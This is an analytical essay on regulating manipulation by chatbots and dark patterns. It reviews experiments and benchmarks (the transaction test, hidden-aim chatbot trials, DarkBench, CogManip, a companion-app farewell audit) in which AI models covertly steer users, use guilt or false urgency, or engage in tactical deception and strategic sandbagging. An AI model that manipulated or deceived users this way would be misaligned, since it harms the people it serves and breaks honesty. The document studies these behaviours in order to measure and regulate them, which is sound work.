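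These are conversational moves, and the rule about leaving describes the open guilt trip almost exactly. A tester could pose as a fifteen-year-old, say goodnight a few hundred times and check the replies. "Excessive" praise is much harder to judge, because somebody has to decide how much praise, say, a user's poem deserved. The rule also leaves out adults, although a recently bereaved man of sixty may be easier to keep talking than a teenager.

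Users who sue may still have to prove what they would otherwise have done. Under Washington's general consumer protection law, a private claimant must show that the unlawful practice injured their business or property, and that the injury would not have happened without it. Lost sleep does not count as such an injury. Money that a teenager spent on a virtual gift does, but the company can argue that she would have bought it anyway. California lets injured users claim at least $1,000 for each violation of SB 243, which avoids arguments about the size of the loss, but the injury must still result from the violation. Rules that don't require proof of a changed decision therefore work best when a public authority enforces them.

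### The case against banning techniques

A ban with no test of effect will sometimes catch harmless conduct. For example, a ban on asking users again about a choice they have already made would cover a chatbot that asks twice whether a user really wants to delete ten years of family photographs. Excessive breadth can also prevent a bill from becoming law. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept from children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of several kinds of harm, because he feared that it would amount to a total ban for minors.

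This is a good reason to choose the banned practices carefully. False claims of scarcity have no honest use, so customers lose nothing if a law bans them. Praise, sympathy and a second "are you sure?" are often honest, so a rule against them needs a qualification such as "persistently" or a test of context. That slows enforcement, but still nobody has to prove what the user would otherwise have decided.

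Companies can also evade a list by rewording. If the law bans a chatbot from saying that it will be lonely, the chatbot may start to say that its virtual cat looks sad. Training could produce this change without any manager planning it. Williams and colleagues found that filtering out bad conversations during training sometimes led to subtler manipulation, and the same could happen when developers train a model to avoid listed phrases while keeping users engaged. The Digital Fairness Act offers some protection. Article 29 bans conduct that undermines compliance with the chapter on digital fairness, and Article 10(1) covers manipulation that is not on the list. But if courts decide that Article 10(1) requires proof of distorted economic behaviour, cases about reworded pleas will again depend on the proof that the blacklist was meant to make unnecessary.

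In the United States, a ban on techniques may violate the right to free speech. False commercial claims have no constitutional protection, so a ban on invented discounts is safe. A ban on a companion chatbot's pleas for company is less clearly safe, because the chatbot isn't selling anything at that moment and may not be saying anything false. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was. The parties later agreed to settle.

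If such output is protected, states may have to prove the causal link that their laws leave out. In *Brown v Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state could not show that the games caused harm. Washington might similarly need evidence that feigned loneliness harms teenagers. Experiments can provide such evidence about teenagers in general, and the state would need it to defend the law but not to prove each case under it.

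Businesses add that strict rules discourage useful products. Some people enjoy a chatbot that coaxes them to practise Spanish every day. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, defended leaving such features on for adults because many like them. A small shop would also have to check what its chatbot says against a list that the Commission can change. These are real drawbacks, though they come mostly from rules on engagement and emotion. Companies lose revenue when they can no longer invent deadlines, but it is hard to see how that deprives their customers of innovation.

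Supporters of the Digital Fairness Act can cite the Commission's estimate that it would prevent 13.7 billion euros of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. That estimate is also a counterfactual claim, and critics can fairly question it. But legislators need to settle such a claim only once for each practice, using averages over many people, whereas the transactional-decision test requires settling one in every case.

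## Measuring changed decisions by experiment

The best argument for keeping the counterfactual in the law is that a randomised experiment can show what customers in general would otherwise have done, which is usually what a regulator needs to know. Random assignment spreads impatient, lonely and thrifty people fairly evenly between the suspect chatbot and the comparison, so if many more people in one group remain customers, the chatbot is very probably the reason.

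An experiment can detect a harmful design that nobody has named, whereas a list of techniques covers only what its drafters thought of. An experiment can also show that a suspicious-looking design has no effect, and it could supply the kind of proof that *Compass Banca* requires.

Companies already run such experiments, called A/B tests, on their own pages to find out what sells. But a design can sell more because it tricks people or because it explains the product better, and sales figures don't distinguish the two.

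### How the transaction test works

Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *The transaction test*, complain that the debate about dark patterns "infers manipulation from effectiveness". They took the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive as their model and devised an experiment that measures whether a design leads people to choices that are worse by their own standards. It works like this:

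1. The experimenter finds out what some feature of a product is worth to a participant. Suppose Ana would pay 4 euros to stop a company selling her data.
2. Ana then chooses between two versions of the product that differ only in that feature and in price. The version that sells her data is 1.50 euros cheaper.
3. Since she values the protection at more than it costs, she should pay for it. If she takes the cheaper version, the experimenter records an inconsistent choice. (It would also be inconsistent to pay for protection that cost more than she thought it was worth.)
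4. Some participants, picked at random, see a plain page, and others see the suspect design. The design fails the test if it produces a larger share of inconsistent choices than the plain page.

The test compares the designs to show whether the suspect page changed decisions, and compares each choice with the person's own valuation to show whether the change was for the worse. Consumer law similarly requires both an impaired ability to decide and a different decision.

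### What the two studies found

The European Commission paid for the first study, which had 7,430 participants in Spain, Italy, Germany, Poland, Bulgaria and Sweden. They stated what data protection was worth to them, on a scale from nothing to 5 euros or more, and then chose between two entertainment packages. The experimenters set the discount for giving up data protection 2.50 euros below each person's stated value. Participants earned 5 euros if their choice was consistent with the value they had stated, and 50 cents otherwise.

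The second study, with 409 people in Italy, addressed the worry that this method relies on people knowing what their privacy is worth, which they may not. Bogliacino and colleagues assigned each participant a value for every feature and paid them the difference between the value of the package they chose and its price. Choosing the package with data protection always earned them more.

| Study | Design | Inconsistent choices |
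|---|---|---|
| First | Plain page | 38% |
| First | Privacy terms hidden behind three dots | about 50% |
| First | Emotional label ("Don't waste time...") | about 44% |
| First | The same label with a picture matched to the user's personality | about 48% |
| Second | Plain page | 36% |
| Second | Privacy terms hidden behind three dots | 79% |
| Second | Emotional design favouring the worse package | 53% |
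| Second | Emotional design favouring the better package | 21% |

In the first study, the three dark patterns together raised the share of inconsistent choices from 38% to 47% among participants who received a little extra pay to explain their choice. These participants stood in for the law's reasonably attentive consumer.

Hiding the terms had the largest effect in both studies, and the reason is fairly clear from the second study. A participant who didn't click on the dots saw two packages that looked alike except for price, and sensibly took the cheaper one. The page had left out the one fact that mattered, much as a chatbot does when it mentions a rival's price rise but not the rival's price. Hiding the terms lowered average earnings from 4.1 points with the plain page to 2.9.

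Other participants in the first study chose under time pressure and lost money for each second they took. Even on the plain page, 45% of them chose inconsistently. This is useful evidence about false deadlines because it suggests that haste makes people choose worse, whatever they would have chosen with more time. It is an imperfect measure, since the unhurried group had also been paid to reflect, and a midnight deadline puts much less pressure on people than a running clock. The dark patterns raised the hurried group's figure only to 51%. Bogliacino and colleagues suspect that time pressure had already led many of the people whom the designs would have affected to choose inconsistently.

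The experimenters also tested a remedy by showing some participants a summary of their package after they chose it and requiring them to confirm or change it. This made almost no difference, so a confirmation step may not undo the effect of a misleading page. A week's delay, like the one the Italian authority wanted from Compass Banca, might work better, but the experimenters didn't test that.

More than a third of people chose inconsistently even on a plain page. Some were probably careless, and others may have taken the final instruction, to select the package they preferred, literally and forgotten that they were paid for consistency. This is a limited problem because the test compares designs and everyone received the same instruction.

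### One design that helped and harmed

The two emotional designs in the second study both used a coloured tag, a coloured button and a highlighted feature to draw the eye to one package. Inconsistent choices rose by 18 percentage points, after adjustment for details such as the order of the packages, when that package sold people's data, and fell by 15 points when it offered data protection.

A regulator who banned coloured buttons with catchy tags would have banned both designs. So would one who banned any page that changed many decisions, since both did. Bogliacino and colleagues argue that only their test separates the design that harms consumers from the one that helps them, and that regulators who can't separate them will discourage companies from improving their pages. (The helpful design improved people's choices more clearly than their finances. Earnings rose by an amount too small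 to distinguish from chance, though with about a hundred people per design the study could easily have missed a modest gain.)

Manipulation seems to be a fault in how someone exerts influence, so influence that benefits a person can still be manipulative. A company could therefore pass the transaction test while manipulating its customers. The test measures harmful influence on choice, and its results are evidence of manipulation only where there are separate grounds for thinking the influence was improper.

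But the reply doesn't justify a crude list of techniques. A coloured button that points to the better of two packages probably doesn't manipulate anybody, and if it doesn't, a rule that counts it as manipulation is wrong. A better rule would depend on what the design conveyed. The harmful version tagged a package "Selected for you!", which was misleading because that package was worse for every participant. The same tag on the better package would be more or less true. So a process rule based on faults in the message can distinguish the two designs, provided someone knows which package suits the customer.

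Chatbots can also be as effective at misleading people as at correcting them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. When allowed to lie, the models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and participants rated the model that argued for the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it. Instructing the models to use only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to promote the conspiracy. It would have been hard to tell the two kinds of conversation apart by measuring only how far beliefs moved, and much easier by fact-checking the transcripts.

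### Applying the test to a conversation

The transaction test would work well for the renewal case. Researchers could tell participants that a subscription is worth 12 euros a month to them and costs 15, pay them accordingly, and have them ask a chatbot to cancel. An honest chatbot would cancel the subscription. If the other chatbot falsely claimed a discount to 10 euros, every participant who stayed for it would lose 3 euros a month, and the researchers would count the choice as inconsistent. They could use the same method to test nine pleas to stay.

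The test would work less well where the chatbot tries to change what a person values. Bogliacino and colleagues concede that their results would be biased if a design changed people's preferences, but they think this seldom happens, because a web page that hides a baggage fee isn't trying to change anyone's views about baggage. A chatbot may well be trying to change a user's views. If it persuades Ana, with sound reasons, that the data in question is trivial, and she takes the cheaper package, the test records a mistake even though she has learned something. If the reasons were false and the experimenter measured her valuation again afterwards, her choice would look consistent with it, and the test would record no mistake.

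Assigning the values avoids this problem but limits what the experiment can test. Participants who know that privacy is worth 4 euros in the game have no reason to listen to arguments about what it is worth in life. The experiment can therefore test lies about prices and terms, but not a companion chatbot's efforts to make talking to it seem more important than sleep.

### From a group to one user

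A trial gives only a range of probabilities for any one person, as the earlier figures for the false discount showed, and the range can be much wider than in that example. Suppose that, in a trial so large that chance plays no part, 40% of people buy under a neutral design and 50% buy under a manipulative one.

People fall into four types according to what they would do under each design. The trial reveals how many buy in each group, but not how many people there are of each type. Both of these populations, counted per hundred people, would produce exactly the same results:

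| Type of person | Fewest decisions changed | Most decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Buys under either design | 40 | 0 |
| Buys only under the manipulative design | 10 | 50 |
| Buys only under the neutral design | 0 | 40 |
| Buys under neither | 50 | 10 |

To derive the limits, let A be the number of people who would buy under both designs. The manipulative design has 50 buyers, so 50 − A of them would not have bought under the neutral design. The neutral design has 40 buyers, so 40 − A of them would not have bought under the manipulative one. Neither A nor 40 − A can be negative, so A is between 0 and 40. Therefore, between 10 and 50 of the 50 people who bought under the manipulative design would not have bought under the neutral one. For any one of them, the probability that the design changed their decision is between 20% and 100%.

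Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, proved that bounds of this kind are as tight as the data allow. For a randomised trial, with P₁ as the share who buy under the manipulative design and P₀ as the share who buy under the neutral one, the general formulas are:

- Lower bound: (P₁ − P₀) / P₁, or zero if that is negative.
- Upper bound: (1 − P₀) / P₁, or 100% if that is more.

The upper formula holds because a design can win over only people who would not have bought under the neutral one. Here there are 60 such people per hundred, more than the 50 buyers, so the upper limit is 100%. A bigger trial would not narrow the range. It would estimate the 40% and the 50% more precisely but reveal nothing more about who belongs to which type.

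Extra assumptions narrow the range. If the manipulative design never puts anyone off, the probability is exactly 20%, and Tian and Pearl show that a figure calculated on this assumption remains a valid lower bound when the assumption is false. The probability can reach 100% only if the design repels everyone who would have bought from a plain page, which is hard to believe. If it repels at most 5 in every hundred people, then at least 35 would buy under either design, it won over at most 15, and the probability is at most 30%. On that evidence, a customer who had to prove that the design more likely than not changed their decision would lose, even though the design changed thousands of decisions and the customer's might have been one of them.

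### When the average is zero

By the same arithmetic, many decisions can change even when the average effect is zero. Suppose 40% of people buy under each design. The manipulative design must then win over exactly as many people as it puts off, but that number could be anything from 0 to 40 in every hundred. At the upper limit, 80 people in every hundred decide differently because of the design, while total sales stay the same.

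A less extreme case could easily arise with a companion chatbot that pleads with users not to leave. Suppose half its users have mentioned living alone. The plea raises the share of them who stay from 20% to 60%, but it annoys the other users, and their share falls from 60% to 20%. Overall, 40% stay with or without the plea, so the company can truthfully report that it has no average effect. Among the users who mentioned living alone, though, the lower bound is 40 out of 60, or 67%, so one who stayed after the plea probably did so because of it.

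Counting mistakes instead of sales doesn't remove the problem. Bogliacino and colleagues describe a market in which a new, cheaper offer without data protection would suit most customers, but inertia keeps many of them on the old one. A company then makes the new offer the default. In an invented example, 60 of every 100 customers would gain by switching and 40 would lose. On a plain page, 30 of the 60 fail to switch, which makes 30 mistakes. With the new default, only 5 of the 60 fail to switch, but inertia leaves 25 of the other 40 with an offer that is bad for them. The total is still 30 mistakes, so a test that compares the number of mistakes would pass the design.

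Bogliacino and colleagues consider this the right result, because a ban would deprive the majority of a better deal. A regulator who adds up everyone's gains and losses might agree. But the 25 people whose data the company is now selling could fairly ask why its help to other customers should excuse what it did to them. The case for leniency is also weaker for an adaptive chatbot. Unlike a web page, which has only one default, a chatbot could recommend the new offer only to the customers it suits, if it can tell the two kinds apart.

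### Chatbots with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial of conversations with a chatbot. Their 233 participants each worked through three imaginary situations, either purchases, such as a fitness tracker or weight-loss medication, or emotional troubles, such as a quarrel with a close friend. For each situation, the researchers designed one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that didn't exist and a cheap one with costly subscription fees. Participants rated the options, discussed them with the chatbot for at least ten turns and rated them again.

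All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, but their instructions differed. A neutral chatbot had to serve the user's interests. Another had a hidden aim: it would score 100 points for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two and nothing for the good one. A further version had the same aim and a list of eleven manipulative tactics, including flattery, urgency and guilt. The table gives the share of decisions that changed for the worse or for the better:

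| Chatbot | Purchases: worse | Purchases: better | Emotional: worse | Emotional: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

These effects are large, and they are more informative than a count of changed minds because the researchers had decided in advance which options were bad. But their size depends on the baseline, which was a neutral chatbot that moved many people to the best option. The difference between it and the manipulative chatbots therefore combines the harm that the manipulative chatbots did with the help that they withheld. Another group who talked to nobody would have separated the two. More than a quarter of purchase decisions got worse after people talked to the neutral chatbot, so it wasn't harmless either. Participants were also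 choosing for an imaginary person with imaginary money, which may have made them easier to lead.

Adding the list of tactics made no detectable difference. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm, and they worry about systems that nobody explicitly designed to manipulate. Their results support the worry only in part. The chatbot without the list still had instructions to influence people covertly, and to consider the weaknesses associated with each participant's personality before replying. That is a long way from a shop assistant with a sales target. What the comparison does show is that two chatbots with different instructions about technique can produce nearly identical outcomes, so the outcome alone is a poor guide to the method. (Google DeepMind's much larger study found a similar mismatch.)

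### Covert and open persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, report a field experiment in which hidden persuasion did not move people more than open persuasion did. The result was nearly the opposite, which suggests that manipulation is not simply a stronger kind of influence. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot for eight weeks that quietly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

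Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The open conversation gave more opportunity for persuasion than the covert chatbot, which could try only when economic policy came up. Most people probably don't ask a chatbot about that very often, while the open conversation was about nothing else. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, contacted their participants again in September 2026, an effect of 12.9 points immediately after the conversation had shrunk to 1.9. The 21-point effect might also be quite different if measured after a few months.

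Still, the unequal dose is part of the explanation as well as a flaw in the comparison. A chatbot that must conceal its purpose can't keep raising the subject, press an argument when the user resists or set out all its evidence, because any of these would reveal that purpose. Costello and colleagues point to research suggesting that language models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of relevant evidence, which a covert chatbot has to limit.

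Velez and colleagues infer that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. That is reasonable for politics but less reassuring for subscriptions, because a company can force users to talk to its chatbot by making it the only way to cancel.

A shopping experiment compared covert and open influence on more equal terms. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 people choose an electronic book to keep, having secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Because the choice of sponsored books was random, shoppers with no push in either direction would pick one about 20% of the time, so the researchers had a natural baseline. The results were:

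| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% |

Hiding the attempt made the persuader considerably less effective. Even when it didn't hide the attempt, only 22% of participants reported noticing any bias. The labels and the warning reduced its success by less than 6 points, a difference that could have been due to chance.

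Concealment can still help a persuader. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment on 60 British policy questions in which a simple label again did little. Showing people the chatbot's persuasive instructions, however, reduced its influence by an estimated 2 points or more on every question. Users who have read the instructions know what to discount, which they can't learn from the word "sponsored" alone.

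Concealment therefore makes a given message more effective, because people don't make allowances for the influence, but it also limits what the message can contain. Which of these matters more depends on the setting, so the size of an effect doesn't show how covert the influence was. A regulator who ranked chatbots by how many minds they changed would put one that debated people openly near the top and one that secretly argued with them for eight weeks near the bottom.

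Salvi and colleagues also ran something close to a disclosure test. Participants chose whether to swap their book for a dollar, then chose again after learning which books the shop had been promoting. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them, and by about 1 point in the search group. Most people who had kept their book the first time still wanted it. But they could swap it only for a dollar, not for a different book, so the result can't show how many would have chosen the same title from an honest shop.

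## Counting manipulative techniques in chatbot conversations

To count manipulative techniques, a tester reads what the chatbot wrote and records how often it used false urgency, appeals to guilt or other techniques on a list. This measures the model's propensity, or how often it uses manipulative techniques under stated conditions. Unlike an experiment on changed decisions, the count doesn't require participants, a baseline or a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Efficacy is how far the model changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a baseline. A developer might hope that propensity, which is easier to measure, predicts efficacy.

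### From a list of techniques to a rate

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often the renewal chatbot manipulates customers who try to leave. It would:

1. choose the techniques to look for, such as false urgency, guilt and threats
2. write a rule for recognising each one
3. collect conversations with real customers, with testers or with a second language model that plays the customer
4. label every reply, using people or an LLM judge (a language model that applies the rules to another model's conversations)
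5. report a rate, such as the share of replies with at least one technique

Each step involves a choice that affects the result. For example, a rule that counts any mention of a deadline is easy to apply but also counts honest deadlines. Limiting the rule to false deadlines brings it closer to what the regulator wants, but then nobody can apply it without the company's price list.

Simulated customers cost less than real ones, but chatbots may treat them differently. When Akbulut and colleagues told a model to use manipulative techniques, it did so in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users and 30.3% of its replies to people. They think the gap probably exists because real and simulated participants behave differently.

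The measured rate also depends on whether replies or conversations are counted. If a chatbot uses a technique in 9% of its replies, scattered at random, about 38% of five-reply conversations will contain it at least once. A company could therefore report 9% and a consumer group 38% for the same chatbot, and both figures would be accurate.

### DarkBench and CogManip

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that anyone can run on a new model. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, built one from 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of "dark pattern". They ran it on fourteen models, taking one reply per prompt, and used three of those models as judges. The table gives the average share of replies that each judge flagged:

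| Pattern | What counts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it | 49% | 66% | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship | 49% | 73% | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing dangerous content on request | 56% | 50% | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Posing as a person | 18% | 40% | 35% |
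| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 15% | 19% | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Bending the truth to agree with the user | 4% | 8% | 13% |
| Average | | 32% | 43% | 48% |

The published figure of 48% of conversations containing dark patterns matches GPT-4o's labels. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, it would have been 32%. The ranking of the models varied less between judges than the rates did. All three judges gave the four Claude models the lowest averages and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B the highest. On GPT-4o's labels, the averages ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for those two. All fourteen models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

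DarkBench counts some responses that do not manipulate the user. A model that writes an essay praising starvation diets has done something dangerous, but it has not manipulated the person who requested it. In one user-retention prompt, someone asked the chatbot to talk to them every day because it seemed friendly, and Llama 3 70B replied that it would be delighted to. That may be a bad idea, but it is what the user wanted.

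The benchmark would also miss the false discount. Kran and colleagues left out fake urgency because chatbots rarely use time limits, and they could not test the private instructions companies give chatbots in their products. They suggest that shaming people who decline may be common in models built to push subscriptions. In a successor, *DarkBench+*, Liu, Jing and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks cover too few patterns.

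*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in longer conversations. In one of its 1,000 scenarios, someone who is about to retire and cannot afford to lose any money asks whether to put their pension savings into bank deposits or riskier products. GPT-4o plays the user. The model under test receives a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. Before each reply, it has to write down its reasoning, which the judge sees but the user does not.

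| | DarkBench | CogManip |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 6 | 15 |
| Conversation | One prompt, one reply | Four turns with a simulated user |
| Hidden goal | None | Yes |
| Evidence for the judge | The prompt and reply | The conversation and the model's stated reasoning |
| Score | Share of replies flagged | 0 to 10 per technique, 150 in total |
| Highest scores | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 |

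Those four models averaged more than 30 points on CogManip, significantly above the other nine. GPT-5.4 was not among the four, although it ranked near the top for general ability, so a capable model is not necessarily manipulative.

A transcript alone can't show whether a chatbot that agrees with a mistaken user is also mistaken or is humouring them. Comparing the model's reasoning with its reply can help. Yue and colleagues count the agreement as manipulation only if the reasoning includes an acknowledgement of the user's error. This method depends on the stated reasoning being a reasonably accurate account of why the model replied as it did, and Kran and colleagues cite research that found such reasoning generally untrustworthy.

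The instructions also produced some of the result, because they told each model to plan how to reach its hidden goal and never to mention it. Two of the three most common techniques were "tactical deception", which includes claiming to be neutral while pursuing a preset goal, and "strategic sandbagging", which means hiding a preference behind apparent uncertainty or neutrality. A model that obeyed its instructions would be counted as using both. This is a fair test of what happens when a company gives a chatbot a secret agenda, but not of how the model behaves without one.

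In a further test, Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. Its scores for emotional blackmail and for encouraging dependence each fell by more than a point. Its score for strategic sandbagging rose, which they suggest may reflect the model's cautious phrasing. If they are right, the measure sometimes counts ordinary even-handedness as sandbagging.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

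De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for open guilt trips in products as customers use them, which neither benchmark does. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of conversations, the share that included a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and people who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye.

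They then audited six popular companion apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and said goodbye, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. Across 1,200 farewells, 37% of the replies used one of six tactics, such as inducing guilt ("You're leaving already?") or arousing curiosity by offering a selfie. If about 12% of conversations include a goodbye, these tactics would appear in only about 4% of all conversations.

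De Freitas and colleagues also tested the tactics' effects in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to fourteen times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, but enjoyment did not, so some people presumably stayed to argue. The same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. A company that measured only the next ten minutes would therefore judge the tactics successful, even though they may later drive users away.

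### Whether the labels are right

The offer of a selfie is a tactic only because of its timing, since halfway through a conversation it would be small talk. Other labels depend on facts outside the conversation, such as whether an appeal to fear exaggerates the danger. Suppose a chatbot opposes police use of facial recognition and warns that innocent people will go to jail. Police have jailed innocent people because of the technology, so whether the warning is exaggerated depends on how often that happens, and a supporter and an opponent of the technology may well disagree.

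Researchers check labels by measuring how often two readers agree. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In DarkBench, kappa between the judge models and human annotators was at least 0.90 for harmful content but between 0.42 and 0.56 for sneaking. The published agreement figures imply that people found sneaking in slightly more than half of the replies they checked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled about half of them as sneaking, and GPT-4o about three quarters. The reported rate of sneaking, the most common dark pattern in the headline results, therefore depends a good deal on the choice of judge.

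Judges may also be partial. The Gemini judge found less brand bias in Gemini models than the other two judges did.

CogManip's labels are less reliable. Yue and colleagues told their judge model not to "give 0 lightly" and said that a single extra sympathetic sentence could count as manipulation. Fourteen people scored 1,680 of the conversations, and some used nearly the whole scale while others stayed near the bottom. After the researchers adjusted for these differences, the correlation between human and machine scores was 0.459. That is higher than chance would produce, but it leaves about four fifths of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other.

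When Akbulut and colleagues tested their judge on clear examples labelled by professors who study manipulation and influence, it was right 95% of the time. On borderline replies, it matched ordinary people's labels only 57% of the time. The professors also labelled a small sample of the borderline replies. Their labels agreed with the judge's slightly more often than chance, and with ordinary people's slightly less often than chance. Akbulut and colleagues think this suggests that the judge has learned a more stable idea of manipulation than laypeople have. The results may equally mean that nobody has a stable idea of what counts as manipulation in borderline cases.

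### What a few false alarms do to a rate

Suppose a chatbot sends 10,000 replies and 2% of them are manipulative. An LLM judge catches 90% of the manipulative replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others, which sounds respectable. The result would be:

| Reply | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not manipulative | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

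Only 180 of the 670 flags, or 27%, are correct. The judge's reported rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. The errors also make chatbots harder to compare. A chatbot with manipulation in 0.5% of its replies would get a reported rate of 5.4%, so a fourfold difference in true rates would look trivial.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share caught − false-alarm rate)

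Here the correction gives (6.7 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 1.7 ÷ 85, which is the true 2%. But the result is sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the tester wrongly assumed a rate of 6%, the estimate would fall below 1%, and at 4% it would exceed 3%.

These numbers are invented but plausible. On the clear examples, the Google DeepMind judge caught 94% of the manipulative replies, and its other scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the rest. Its flags were correct 93% of the time, but only because nearly 40% of the examples were manipulative. If only 2% of replies were manipulative and the error rates stayed the same, most of its flags would be wrong.

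The judge seems to do better than that on easy conversations. In simulated chats where the model only had to help the user reach a decision, the judge flagged 1.9% of replies, so its false-alarm rate there can't have been much above 2%. A chatbot that argues for one side produces many more borderline replies, and the judge probably makes more mistakes on those.

A regulator can easily have a person check the flagged replies, since reading 670 takes far less time than reading 10,000. The 20 that the judge missed would stay hidden unless someone also read a sample of the rest. False alarms are a bigger problem in a tool that warns users as they chat. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested a prototype of such a tool, which looked for 17 tactics. If nearly three in four warnings were wrong, users would learn either to ignore them or to distrust honest advice.

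### Google DeepMind's test of both measures

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity and efficacy in the same study, using Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The conversations concerned public policy, investments or health. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, rated it again and then had a chance to act on it. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

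- **Cards.** They read six flip cards that favoured one side.
- **Goal only.** They had at least five exchanges with a chatbot that secretly argued for one side, with instructions not to invent facts or deceive.
- **Techniques.** They talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal of the same kind and instructions to use manipulative techniques.

The researchers looked for eight techniques: appealing to guilt, appealing to fear, vilifying other groups, making false promises, creating false urgency or scarcity, pressuring the user to conform, making users doubt their perception, and making them doubt the people and institutions around them.

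Participants believed the actions involved small sums of real money. In the policy part, they could sign a petition or donate some of their bonus. In the finance part, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, then could ask to see an adviser or stake an extra bonus on their choice. In the health part, they compared two supplements and could ask for advice or give up part of their bonus for a trial pack. The researchers explained afterwards that the charities, funds and supplements were all invented.

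In the table, a view "hardened" if it moved at least halfway from its starting point to the extreme, counting only people who began neutral or on the side being argued. The others could "change sides". The percentages come from the study's published counts:

| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view hardened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
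| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: view hardened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: view hardened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
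| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy conversations, the chatbot told to use manipulative techniques used them in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the chatbot given only a goal. The most common were appeals to fear, vilifying other groups and appeals to guilt. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two chatbots. On a five-point scale, participants rated both chatbots about equally helpful and the one using more techniques only slightly less balanced (3.5 against 3.7), so user ratings would be a poor way to detect manipulation.

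Across all three subjects, the two chatbots differed significantly on three of twelve outcomes: hardened views in finance, hardened views in health and changed sides in health. Each time, the chatbot told to use manipulative techniques had the larger effect. But the researchers counted techniques only in the policy conversations, because they had validated the judge only there. The finding that more techniques did not bring more change therefore rests on that one subject.

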